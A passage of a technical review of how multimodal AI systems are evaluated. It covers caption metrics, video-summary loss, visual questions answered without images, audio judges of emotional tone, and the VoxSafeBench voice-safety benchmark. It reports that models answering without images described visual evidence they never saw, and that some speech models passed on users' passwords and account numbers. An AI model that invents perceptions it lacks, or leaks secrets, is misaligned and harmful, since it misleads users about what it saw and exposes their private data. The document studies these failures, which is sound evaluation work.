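- **Word order.** In 34% of cases, a correct caption did not outscore a scrambled version of itself.
- **Nonsense.** For one photograph of a giraffe, "The color of the grass is giraffe" scored 0.736, while the correct answer, brown, scored 0.405.

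The 46% is probably somewhat too high. A language model wrote the captions, and workers found fault with 255 of the 2,000 they checked, so some pairs may not have had a clear right answer.

CLIP also has a limit of 77 tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *BEiTScore*, Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026) put errors into long captions after that point, and CLIPScore's accuracy was 0%. The correct and incorrect captions are identical up to the cut-off, so they get the same score.

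### Metrics and judges in 2025 and 2026

Most of the leading metrics now process the image and the caption together. FLEUR prompts LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, to grade the caption, and EXPERT uses a similar model trained further for scoring. VQAScore is the probability that a model answers "Yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the caption describes. BEiTScore is a much smaller network that Gomes and colleagues trained first on pairs of correct and incorrect captions and then on human ratings.

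They compared these metrics with CLIPScore and its newer relative, PAC-S++. The table shows each metric's rank correlation with the Flickr8K-Expert ratings, then its percentage of correct choices on three contrast tests. SugarCrepe adds, replaces or swaps words in captions. VALSE covers several areas, including counts, relations and actions. Each Winoground item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and a metric must match all of them correctly.

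| Metric | Human ratings | SugarCrepe | VALSE | Winoground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (smaller model) | 52.3 | 77.1 | 64.2 | 8.5 |
| PAC-S++ (larger model) | 57.4 | 82.2 | 73.8 | 9.8 |
| FLEUR | 53.0 | 88.0 | 87.7 | 28.8 |
| EXPERT | 56.7 | 89.7 | 85.2 | 28.3 |
| VQAScore | 41.0 | 92.0 | 85.6 | 44.8 |
| BEiTScore (larger model) | 60.2 | 88.7 | 89.2 | 34.5 |

Guessing would score 16.7% on Winoground, and people score 85.5%. PAC-S++ agrees with human ratings better than FLEUR and EXPERT but scores below chance on Winoground. VQAScore agrees with the ratings least and does best on Winoground. The rated captions are short, and many probably have errors that are obvious from the objects alone, so an evaluator who needs a metric to tell who is riding whom has to test that separately.

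*Rigel* (Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same peak agreement. Its metric builds on a small version of Qwen3-VL, a language model that accepts images and video. The metric estimates the probability p_k of each grade k from 1 to 5 and computes the average grade, Σ k × p_k. On Flickr8K-Expert it reached 59.9 without human reference captions and 59.0 with them, so the references no longer helped. They still helped on VATEX-EVAL, a set of rated video captions, where the correlation (this time τ_b) was 42.1 without references and 50.8 with nine.

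Developers also use general-purpose models as judges. *Do We Really Need Multimodal Emotion Language Models Larger Than 1B Parameters?* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to compare captions about people's emotions in 10,000 samples, giving it eight frames from each clip. The frames showed the faces, but the judge received no audio, so it could not check whether a caption described the speaker's tone of voice correctly.

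*CapProbe* (2026) objects that judges grade inconsistently from one run to the next, and that the references some of them use often come from similar models. It instead has a language model answer questions about the picture using only the caption, much like the question-based tests of sign language translation. *ITIScore* (2026) generates a new image from the caption and measures how consistent it is with the original.

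### ViSIL and the information lost in a video summary

A video summary may combine sentences with still images, which a comparison of texts can't handle. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ViSIL*, propose to measure how much information from the video the summary loses. Ideally they would calculate how probable the video is given the summary, but no current model can supply that probability. They therefore use a detailed written caption C in place of the video's content. For a video V and a summary S, the score is

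ViSIL = log [P(C | V) / P(C | S)]

This is a version of the conditional mutual information used earlier for voice and text, calculated for a single video instead of as an average. If someone with the summary can predict the caption as well as someone with the video, the score is 0. A higher score means a greater loss. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that accepts video, writes the detailed caption.
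2. GPT-5 picks up to 20 keywords from it, such as objects and actions, and these are blanked out.
3. Gemini 2.0 Flash guesses the missing words, once with the video and once with only the summary.
4. The probabilities of the correct words are multiplied together and put into the formula, using the geometric mean of three runs.

Suppose a caption has three blanks. With the video, the model gives the correct words probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. With the summary, it gives them 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. The products are 0.648 and 0.162, a ratio of 4. The score is therefore log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms, and all of the loss comes from the second word.

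Li and colleagues tested the score on 57 videos. As expected, summaries with a higher loss led to more wrong answers to questions about the video, but the relation was weak. The correlation between loss and correct answers was −0.18 and −0.13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on two benchmarks and −0.23 for people, so the score accounted for about 2% to 5% of the variation. All three results were statistically significant, but the −0.18 result rests on 162 observations from only 20 questions, and treating observations from the same question as independent can make a result look more certain than it is.

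The score was more useful for choosing between summaries. When Li and colleagues used it to select summaries that balanced information loss against length, those summaries led to correct answers 63% of the time, compared with 56% for text-only summaries that took equally little processing.

Another result raises doubts about whether ViSIL captures what pictures add. People and Gemini answered more questions correctly when a summary included more images. With three images, people answered 78.6% correctly, close to the 80.4% after watching the full video. Yet the average ViSIL scores were similar for summaries with no images, one image and three. A measure of lost information should improve when added images help people understand the video, though Li and colleagues take the similar scores as a sign that the metric doesn't favour any format.

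The written caption may be the reason. If it omits a detail, a summary is not penalized for omitting it too, and a visual detail that is hard to put into words may never become a keyword. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the text of the summaries, so making the same mistake in both places would make the summary look better. Because the score measures only what is missing, adding a false sentence does not necessarily raise it.

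Li and colleagues left out sound, although their definition of a video includes the audio track. They also warn against comparing scores from different evaluating models. Each model assigns its own probabilities, so a loss of 1.4 from one may not mean the same as a loss of 1.4 from another.

In a separate test, people and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether a summary matched a video. Swapping in the wrong images lowered people's accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points. Gemini's accuracy fell to 50%, from 100% on one benchmark and 77.8% on the other, while changes to the text hardly affected it. The test used only six videos, but it shows that a judge that can see the pictures may still rely mainly on the words.

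### Answering questions without the image

Visual question answering is a common test of whether a model understands pictures. To find out how well a model can do with the text alone, researchers remove the image and ask the same questions. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) did this with four leading models on six benchmarks. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. They often described the missing image in detail as if they could see it.

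Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. The table shows the results for GPT-5.1, one of the three. MMMU-Pro covers academic subjects, MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine, and MicroVQA covers microscopy.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Without images | With images | Questions left | With images, on those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
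| MMMU-Pro | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 428 of 1,730 | 67.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% | 514 of 2,000 | 41.1% |
| MicroVQA | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% | 240 of 1,042 | 15.4% |

The share of accuracy that remains depends partly on lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 47.9%, so it kept 63% of its original accuracy. Random guessing, which scores 25%, would have kept a third. Measured from the guessing level, GPT-5.1 kept (47.9 − 25)/(76.0 − 25), or about 45%.

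Luck also affects which questions are removed. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one is right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, so filtering would remove about half of even a perfect benchmark. The actual losses were 74% to 77%, so many questions did contain clues to their answers, but not all the removed ones were faulty. As with SLU-2K, this kind of filtering can push scores below chance, which helps explain GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA. Asadi and colleagues advise using the reduced sets only to compare the models used for the filtering.

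Some questions hint strongly at their answers. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on 522 visual tasks with the images and videos removed. One question was about what had created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing. The model correctly answered that it was a flood or mudslide, and described visual evidence it could not have seen. It also correctly answered a left-or-right question about a hockey puck without the video, though it had failed three times with the video. Models can also answer some questions using common sense. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), models that received random noise instead of images averaged over 95% on ordinary scenes, but did much worse on scenes that defied common sense.

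A model's score without images is only a minimum estimate of how much of a benchmark can be answered from the text alone, because a different model or prompt may do better. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from that benchmark, it beat the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

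*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five models answered 2,190 of 4,751 questions correctly without the image. But GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79% of the questions. These refusals also make the count harder to interpret, because they don't show whether the model could have guessed the answers.

These experiments show that a high score on such a benchmark doesn't prove that a model can see. They don't show that the model ignores an image when it has one, and Asadi and colleagues explicitly make no such claim. A doctor may guess a diagnosis from a patient's notes and still examine the X-ray. Let G be the share of questions that a model gets right only with the image, and L the share it gets right only without it. Then

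accuracy with images − accuracy without images = G − L

GPT-5.1's accuracy on MMMU-Pro is 28.1 percentage points higher with the image than without it, so the image turned a wrong answer into a right one on at least 28.1% of the questions. The model may also have used the image on questions it could have answered without it.

*HumanVQA* (2026) compares models with people who viewed images either briefly or for as long as they liked. It also checked whether questions that could be guessed without the image had distorted its findings. Models scored 49% to 60% without the images and 57% to 94% with them. When the analysis included only the questions each model had missed without the image, the strongest language models still resembled the people with unlimited viewing time, so guessing from the text doesn't explain that result.

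On some benchmarks, models do need the images. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), LLaVA scored 94% on 300 yes-or-no questions with the images and 50% without them, because without them it answered "no" every time. Some new benchmarks include a test without images from the start. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark of this kind, also tests models with the image but without the question.

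If each question is paired with two images that require opposite answers, a model can't beat 50% without the images, just as a transcript-based metric can't on ContraProST. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) used such pairs and found that real images raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 29.7 percentage points. LLaVA gained only 3.7 points, with a confidence interval that included zero, so there was no clear evidence that it used the images on these questions.

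## Automatic judges of voice assistants

A voice assistant's reply can be good without resembling any reference answer, so evaluators often ask a language model to grade it. Some of these judges receive only a transcript of the reply, while others also receive the recording. In recent tests, even judges with the recording often chose a reply that didn't suit the user's tone of voice.

### Grading from a transcript, a recording or a description

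| What the judge receives | What can affect the grade | What may be missed |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of the reply | Facts, relevance, kind or unkind wording | Everything about how the reply sounds |
| Recording of the reply | Words and voice | Any sound that the model does not use |
| Written description of the sound | Words and whatever the description mentions | Any tone that the description omits or gets wrong |

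The user's tone matters too. A judge with a recording of the reply but only a transcript of the user's words may detect that the assistant sounds cheerful, but not that the user sounded upset.

*AEQ-Bench* (Luo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) divides the grading between text and audio judges. It tests empathy with 1,885 English items, each pairing a recorded remark with a short written context. Some items share a recording but differ in context, while others have a speaker say the same words in an amused, disgusted, angry or neutral voice.

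A text judge from OpenAI's GPT-5 series grades three criteria: whether the assistant used both the recording and the context, how natural its reply is, and how much its replies vary between contexts or tones. Audio judges grade whether the reply is coherent and supportive, and how supportive it sounds. Because only the text judge grades variation and naturalness, an assistant that softens its voice for an angry user without changing its words gets no credit for variation. A robotic voice can also get full marks for naturalness if the wording is natural.

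GPT-4o agreed with human raters about which reply sounded more supportive on 88.7% of pairs, while two human raters agreed with each other on 86.5%. Both figures are high partly because Luo and colleagues defined agreement loosely. Raters graded each reply good, fair or poor, and two raters agreed if they put a pair in the same order, or if one gave a tie and the other's grades differed by one step. Two people who picked grades at random would agree on 63% of pairs.

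When Luo and colleagues switched to a five-point scale, audio judging agreed with human ratings only 43% of the time, although it still ranked the assistants in roughly the same order. The best assistants were the hardest to rank. On remarks from a television series, people rated Qwen3-Omni's delivery 0.94 out of 1 and GPT-4o's 0.77. When Qwen3-Omni was the judge, it gave itself 0.84 and GPT-4o 0.99, so bias towards its own voice doesn't explain its disagreement with the human ratings.

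### The same words with a different emotion

*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) tested whether judges use the user's voice when choosing between replies. Each item has one transcript, two recordings of it and two replies. Each reply suits one of the recordings.

The first set contains 189 single remarks, each spoken with two contrasting emotions, such as anger and sadness. Miller and colleagues used synthetic speech because the actors in the original collection often did not convey the emotion clearly. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the replies, with instructions to reflect the emotion without naming it.

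The second set contains 500 pairs of conversations that average about ten turns. Both conversations in a pair have the same words, but the user's mood changes at a different point in each. In one example, a user cheerfully asks for a cheap seafood restaurant and the assistant finds none. The user then asks about Chinese restaurants and a hotel, including whether the hotel's bathrooms are clean. The assistant says guests disagree, and the user ends with "Okay, that's all I need for now."

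In version A, the user sounds frazzled from the second turn on, so the right reply is an apology for not finding a seafood restaurant. In version B, the user sounds happy until the last turn, so the right reply is an apology for the unclear answer about the bathrooms.

The judges had two main tasks. In the pairwise task, which is closest to ordinary use, a judge receives one recording and chooses between the two replies. A judge that ignores the voice gets 50%, as with the contrast pairs for speech translation. In the matching task, the judge receives both recordings and matches each reply to its recording.

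### Finding the step that failed

A wrong choice doesn't show whether the judge misheard the user's emotion or misunderstood what the emotion called for. Miller and colleagues therefore tested these steps separately with two probes. In the perception probe, the judge picks the user's emotion from two options, and for a conversation it must label every user turn correctly. In the response-mapping probe, the judge gets a transcript with the correct emotions written in and chooses the reply.

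Together with the pairwise task, the probes give eight possible results for each item:

| Labels the emotions correctly | Chooses correctly from written labels | Chooses correctly from the recording | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Failure at every step |
| No | Yes | No | Perception bottleneck |
| Yes | No | No | Response-mapping bottleneck |
| Yes | Yes | No | Potemkin failure |
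| No | No | Yes | Accidental success |
| No | Yes | Yes | Shortcut around perception |
| Yes | No | Yes | Shortcut around response mapping |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Reliable judgment |

Suppose a judge wrongly chooses the apology about the restaurant in version B of the hotel conversation. If it also mislabels the user as frazzled from the second turn but chooses correctly when given the correct written labels, it has a perception bottleneck. If it labels all seven turns correctly but still chooses that apology when given the correct labels, the problem is response mapping. A judge that passes both probes and fails only with the recording has the skills but doesn't combine them. Miller and colleagues call this a Potemkin failure, borrowing a term for models that pass simple tests of a concept but can't apply it.

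A judge's correct answers need the same scrutiny. A judge might choose the apology about the bathrooms because the assistant mentioned them most recently. It would then be right about version B without using the voice, and wrong about version A.

One item is weak evidence for a diagnosis, because guessing can produce any of the eight. Each step has two options on single remarks, so a judge that guessed throughout would get each diagnosis 12.5% of the time. Guessing is less likely to succeed on conversations. The chance of guessing all seven labels correctly in the hotel example is 1 in 128.

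### Results on single remarks

The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the judge was instructed to consider only the tone of voice. In the last column, the judge first labeled the emotion in the recording, then used the transcript and that label to choose a reply.

| Judge | Pairwise | Matching | Perception | Response mapping | In two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3 | 91.0 | 76.5 | 96.6 | 74.3 |
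| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1 | 86.0 | 82.0 | 94.3 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0 | 74.0 | 73.5 | 95.5 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7 | 83.1 | 77.2 | 96.6 | 77.0 |
| Nova 2 Pro | 58.4 | 53.6 | 67.1 | 89.7 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.4 | 54.9 | 57.7 | 96.0 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 55.9 | 59.0 | 92.6 | 56.1 |
| Voxtral Small | 53.2 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 83.3 | 56.9 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 48.7 | 49.2 | 54.1 | 78.1 | 53.8 |
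| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 47.9 | 46.1 | 70.3 | 80.7 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 47.1 | 54.1 | 57.4 | 84.7 | 52.6 |

Without the instruction about tone, no judge exceeded 55.2% on the pairwise task. An evaluator who asks an audio model only which reply is better may therefore do little better than chance on such cases.

The models fail in different ways. GPT-4o chooses well from written labels but often misidentifies the emotion, so perception is its main weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro is good at both steps, yet 26% of its results are Potemkin failures, compared with 19% for Gemini 3 Pro. When Gemini 3 Pro passes both probes, it still chooses wrongly from the recording 26% of the time. DeSTA2.5-Audio does so 51% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

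Working in two steps helps the Gemini models considerably. If a judge names the emotion correctly with probability P and maps an emotion to the right reply with probability O, it should choose correctly with probability

PO + (1 − P)(1 − O)

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the estimate is 0.82 × 0.943 + 0.18 × 0.057, or about 78%. The second term covers cases where two mistakes cancel out. The measured result was 78.4%, compared with 60.1% when the model judged the recording directly. Evaluators could therefore improve such a judge without retraining it, but they would need to know in advance which two emotions to ask about.

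Two recordings provide more evidence than one, but this explains only part of the large gap between matching and pairwise accuracy. In the standard statistical model of such choices, a listener who is right 65.3% of the time with one recording would be right about 71% of the time when comparing two, but Gemini 3 Pro reached 91%.

A general preference for one of the replies could explain much of the rest. Suppose a judge gives the reply meant for an angry user 8 points after the angry recording and 7 after the sad one, and gives the reply meant for a sad user 5 and 6. In the pairwise task, it chooses the first reply both times and is right only once, because the voice changes its scores too little to overcome the preference. In the matching task, it is right, because the correct assignment totals 14 points and the wrong one 12.

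Such a preference is possible even though Miller and colleagues consider the replies balanced in quality. In their own check, an automatic judge rated the replies' wording from 1 to 5, and the median difference within a pair was one point for both relevance and naturalness.

Replacing the synthetic remarks with recordings of people left each judge's mix of successes and failures nearly the same, with rank correlations above 0.9. This makes it less likely that the synthetic speech explains the results. The audit tested no models newer than the Gemini 3 series, so the results may not hold for later ones.

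### Results on conversations

For conversations, the most helpful instructions told the judge that the user's tone changes at some point and that it should work out why. Even then, all eleven judges scored between 48.3% and 54.5% on the pairwise task. Here are six of them:

| Judge | Pairwise | Matching | Perception (per turn) | Response mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5 | 65.8 | 88.0 | 70.1 |
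| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.9 | 62.0 | 81.8 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.0 | 79.4 | 88.4 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51.6 | 66.4 | 88.9 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o | 49.2 | 51.6 | 59.6 | 52.3 |
| Nova 2 Pro | 48.3 | 50.5 | 65.5 | 52.3 |

The Gemini models labelled most turns correctly, but one wrong label can change where the mood appears to shift. If a judge is right on 88.9% of turns and its errors are independent, it will label five turns in a row correctly only 56% of the time.

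Even when the judges were given the correct emotions in writing and didn't have to hear them, the best one chose the right reply only 70.3% of the time, and GPT-4o did hardly better than chance. These models often fail to connect a change of mood with the event that caused it.

Conversation length alone does not cause the failure. On an earlier set, where the emotion in the user's last turn was enough to identify the right reply, Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.6% with the whole conversation and 75.4% with only that turn.

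Some of the weaker models mostly chose by position. DeSTA2.5-Audio chose the first reply in 89.4% of cases and Phi-4 in 80.2%. The correct reply came first or second at random, so choosing by position alone would give a score of 50%.

### When listeners disagree

Miller and colleagues gave the pairwise task to ten students from their university and to two of the authors, who worked only on items they had not written. The five participants scored between 87.5% and 93.9% on conversations, with a median of 90%. The median on single remarks was only 63%.

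That 63% includes one author who got all 25 items right. The seven students scored between 54% and 72% on 50 items each, and 62.3% overall. For four of the seven, the 95% confidence interval includes 50%, so their results don't rule out guessing.

The conversations are therefore much stronger evidence against the judges. People could usually tell which reply was right, but the judges could not. The people also had a transcript, but giving it to five of the judges made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, for example, rose only from 54.5% to 55.9%.

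On single remarks, Gemini 3 Pro scores 65.3%, about as well as a typical student. The other 34.7% may not all be errors, because the answer key is based on the emotion the researchers requested from the speech synthesiser. If they requested anger but most listeners hear sadness, a judge that chooses the reply for a sad user is marked wrong even though it agrees with the listeners.

A human score of 62% could mean that listeners heard the intended emotion clearly in about a quarter of the recordings and guessed on the rest (0.25 + 0.75/2 = 0.625), or that some recordings consistently sound like a different emotion. In the first case, a majority vote among many listeners would usually recover the intended answer. In the second, most listeners would choose the unintended emotion for those recordings, which should be removed or relabelled. Scores for each listener can't distinguish these cases,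 but having many people rate the same recordings could.

Evaluators also need to decide what counts as a correct judgment. A real caller is either angry or not, so a judge could in principle be right when most listeners are wrong. Synthetic speech has no speaker with feelings, so a judgment of its emotion can be checked only against the instruction given to the synthesiser or against what people hear. If the evaluation is meant to measure how well an assistant responds to what people hear, a judge should be penalised most for errors on recordings that nearly everyone hears the same way. Where listeners split 60 to 40, its preference should be correspondingly weak.

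Miller and colleagues report each person's accuracy separately because disagreement can reflect real differences between listeners, such as language background. But the 100% score and Gemini 3 Pro's 91% on matching show that the recordings contain differences a judge can use, so the single remarks are still meaningful despite the students' low scores. Those low scores mainly show that 100% is an unreasonable standard for an ordinary judge.

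### Whether audio models rely on words or voice

Perception was a weak point for many of these judges, and Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested it on its own. Their benchmark, LISTEN, contains 7,939 multiple-choice questions about emotion in four conditions:

- **Neutral words.** A speaker says something like "It's eleven o'clock" with varying emotion.
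- **Matching cues.** The words and voice express the same emotion.
- **Conflicting cues.** The words suggest one emotion and the voice another, as in sarcasm.
- **No words.** The recording contains only sounds such as laughter or sighs.

Some models choose "neutral" very often, which can produce correct answers by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated a baseline for each model:

expected accuracy = Σ pᵢqᵢ

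Here pᵢ is the share of questions for which the model chooses emotion i, and qᵢ is the share for which i is correct. A model that uses the recording should beat this baseline.

When the words were neutral, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the emotion from the recording in 34.9% of cases, compared with a baseline of 12.8%. Adding the transcript raised its accuracy to 41.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's from 34.0% to 19.8%. The transcript contained only words already in the recording, so Qwen2.5-Omni apparently gave the written version too much weight.

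When cues conflicted, the models scored between 35.8% and 38.5% from audio alone, below the 39.0% they would have scored by always choosing the most common emotion. They often detected a conflict but tended to interpret it as ridicule or frustration, regardless of the speaker's actual emotion. On sounds without words, they scored between 15.7% and 22.7%, while always choosing the most common emotion would have scored 32.6%.

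Chen and colleagues conclude that the models largely transcribe rather than listen. The results support a weaker claim, since most models clearly beat their baselines on neutral words and must have used some of the sound. The study also compares the models with guessing rather than with human listeners, so it doesn't show how much better a person would do.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 34.9% on LISTEN may be consistent with its 82.0% on Miller and colleagues' perception probe, because the probe offered two contrasting emotions and LISTEN offered up to ten. A judge may be able to tell anger from sadness when those are the only options and still fail to name the emotion without being given options.

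### How another benchmark found near-perfect agreement

*SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for an automatic judge. The benchmark has 1,001 spoken requests in matching Chinese and English versions. Most are requests to read a sentence in a certain way, for instance with laughter or with a gradual rise in volume. Others test whether the assistant responds suitably to a user who sounds angry, elderly or sarcastic. Gemini 3 Pro compares each assistant's spoken reply with that of a fixed baseline system. The rank correlation between Gemini's ranking of the assistants and a human ranking was 0.90 in Chinese and 1.00 in English.

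The judge had an easier task than Miller and colleagues' judges. Liu and colleagues gave it the user's words and the relevant vocal feature in writing, for example "Attitude: Cold", so it didn't need to recognise the feature in the user's voice. The response-mapping probe, in which the same model scored 96.6%, was similar in this respect.

The words of the reply can also help decide the winner. In one comparison, an assistant lost because it left out part of the sentence it was supposed to read. In another, the judge praised "the prosody implied by the text", which suggests that it inferred the reply's tone from the wording. A judge that does this can agree with people whenever suitable words and a suitable voice occur together.

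The two studies also measure agreement at different levels. Miller and colleagues count correct decisions on individual items, while Liu and colleagues compare rankings of only five assistants. Spearman's rank correlation, which they use, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an assistant's two ranks and n is the number of assistants. With five assistants, swapping two neighbours gives Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.90. The Chinese ranking therefore differs from the human one by one such swap. A random order would agree at least this well 5 times in 120.

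A judge that is often wrong can still produce a good ranking, given enough comparisons. Suppose people prefer assistant A to assistant B in 70% of comparisons, and a judge picks the same winner as people only 60% of the time. If its errors are random, it picks A in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of comparisons. Its chance of ranking A first is about 71% over 50 comparisons and above 99% over 1,001.

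Ranking is easier still when assistants differ widely, and in Liu and colleagues' study, overall scores in English ranged from 13.7 to 65.0. People also compared 416 pairs of replies. The share of these pairs on which the judge chose the same winner as people did would be easier to compare with Miller and colleagues' results than a correlation between rankings would be.

Both findings can therefore be right. A judge may be good enough to rank assistants that differ widely, particularly when it is told which vocal feature to look for, and still be unreliable for deciding whether a particular reply suited a particular user. But averaging a judge's scores doesn't remove systematic errors, such as consistently scoring polite wording above a warm voice.

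### Separate scores for sound and sight

Some assistants also have a face. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *UUBench*, tested nine "digital humans", animated characters that reply to a user on video. They used 216 clips of people whose words, voice or movements suggest an unstated need, such as sympathy after quitting a job. The judge scores every reply from −3 to 3 on naturalness, appropriateness and human-likeness, first for the sound, then for the picture and finally for both together. Here are the human-likeness scores of five systems:

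| System | Sound | Picture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | 2.04 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Tavus | 1.89 | 1.08 | 0.90 |
| Vidu | 2.13 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| CyberVerse | 1.92 | −0.30 | 0.45 |
| EmpaAva | 1.92 | −1.24 | −0.42 |

Vidu has the most human-like voice but scores well below Emma when the picture is judged too. CyberVerse and EmpaAva generate their replies with the same model and get identical scores for sound, which suggests the scoring is consistent. A judge that received only the sound would miss the clear difference between their faces.

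Pan and colleagues also score how well a reply addresses the need behind each of the user's cues. A score of zero means an ordinary reply that would fit if the cue needed no special response. For the purpose of the user's remark, such as complaining or asking a question, eight of the nine systems had a positive average, with a maximum of 1.24. For facial expressions, gaze, head movements and gestures, all the averages were negative, from −0.35 to −0.02, so the systems' replies to visual cues were on average a little below adequate.

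The judge reads timestamped descriptions that other models write of the silent frames and of the sound, instead of processing the clips directly. This makes it possible to trace a low score to a particular observation, but the judge can't correct a description that misses a sour tone.

Luo and colleagues gave an audio judge written descriptions of how the replies sounded, alongside the audio. The descriptions tended to be too positive about synthetic voices. Asking for objective descriptions brought the grades closer to human ratings but made them too negative. The researchers concluded that descriptions can't replace the recording.

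Pan and colleagues have not yet compared their judge's scores with human ratings. They plan to do so, and to remove one type of description at a time to find out how much each contributes to the scores.

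## Safety tests in which the risk lies in the voice

Developers run safety evaluations to check whether a system behaves acceptably in use. A speech model should, for example, refuse to help with a crime, keep one user's secrets from another and treat job applicants alike whatever their accents. Evaluators took many of these tests from text models, where any sign of danger has to appear in the writing. A speech model may need to answer the same words differently because of something only the audio contains.

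Instructions for changing a ceiling light bulb are fine for an adult but may be dangerous for a child. A caller who asks about a clinic's opening hours while gasping for breath may need an ambulance. Someone who asks about a medical diagnosis may not want a spoken answer if colleagues are within earshot. All three requests look harmless in a transcript, so a text-only test would count the ordinary answer as correct.

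### The two tiers of VoxSafeBench

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) contains 22 tasks on safety, fairness and privacy, with 26,372 items in English and Chinese. In Tier 1, the risk is in the words. Each item comes as text, as clear speech and as speech with varied speakers and background sounds, so evaluators can check whether a model that behaves well when given text also does so when given speech.

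In Tier 2, the words are harmless and only the sound gives a reason to answer differently. These are the main cues for safety and privacy:

| Cue | Situation | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | A child asks how to do a household repair | Refer the child to an adult |
| Anger | An agitated speaker asks about a sharp tool | Calm the speaker first |
| Slurred speech | A speaker who sounds drunk asks for driving directions | Withhold them and suggest another way home |
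| Child in the background | An adult asks about violent films | Tone down the answer or decline |
| Unsafe background sound | A user wants to broadcast a recording that contains an extremist anthem | Decline |
| Bystanders | A user asks about a sensitive personal matter | Warn the user or wait |

A text model read only the transcript of each Tier 2 item and flagged any request that a cautious assistant would refuse or hedge on. A person then checked that a neutral adult in a quiet room could make the request and get a straight answer. Wang and colleagues rewrote or dropped the items that failed. They released Tier 2 only as audio because a text version would remove the cue.

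Most of the speech is synthetic, which makes it possible to change a speaker's age without changing the words. Three annotators identified the child's voice in 98.5% of the clips they checked and the emotion in 91.2%. Wang and colleagues also had three adults record some of the scripts. With these recordings, the average results for anger, bystanders and the two background cues changed by no more than 3.2 percentage points.

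That comparison did not cover children's voices. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) introduces 70 everyday requests that are safer for adults than for children, but it also uses synthetic child voices, to avoid ethical problems. Neither study therefore shows directly how models respond to real children.

### Results by cue

Wang and colleagues tested eight versions of six models. Before each Tier 2 request, they reminded the model in general terms that the right reply might depend on who was speaking, how they spoke and what was in the background. Models may do worse without this reminder.

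The main score is the awareness rate:

awareness rate = (warnings + refusals) / (all replies)

Warnings and refusals both mention the cue, but a warning still answers the request, while a refusal declines it or redirects the user. The table shows awareness rates as percentages, with both languages combined. "Reasoning" marks versions that work through a problem before they answer.

| Model | Child's voice | Anger | Slurred speech | Child in background | Unsafe background | Bystanders |
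|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.5 | 16.3 | 76.1 | 42.5 | 50.9 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.3 | 20.0 | 40.3 | 32.8 | 33.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni, reasoning | 18.5 | 1.3 | 25.9 | 49.3 | 13.8 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.5 | 0.0 | 12.6 | 0.5 | 8.8 | 14.3 |
| Mimo-Audio, reasoning | 2.0 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 53.0 |
| Mimo-Audio | 4.0 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 20.3 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
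| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| Text models, cue in writing | 92.5 | 88.8 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4o-Audio gave every child a direct answer. Averaged over the eight versions, awareness was 23% for slurred speech, 14% for a child's voice and 5% for anger. Some results differed widely between languages. With a child in the background, Gemini 3 Pro reached 57% in Chinese and 28% in English. The tests in the two languages used different pools of voices, which may account for part of the difference.

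In Tier 1, the models refused between 85% and 99% of openly harmful spoken requests, about the same share as in writing. They protected passwords, account numbers and similar secrets less reliably. Gemini 3 Pro repeated or passed on such details in 23.9% of the written cases and 77.7% of the clearly spoken ones.

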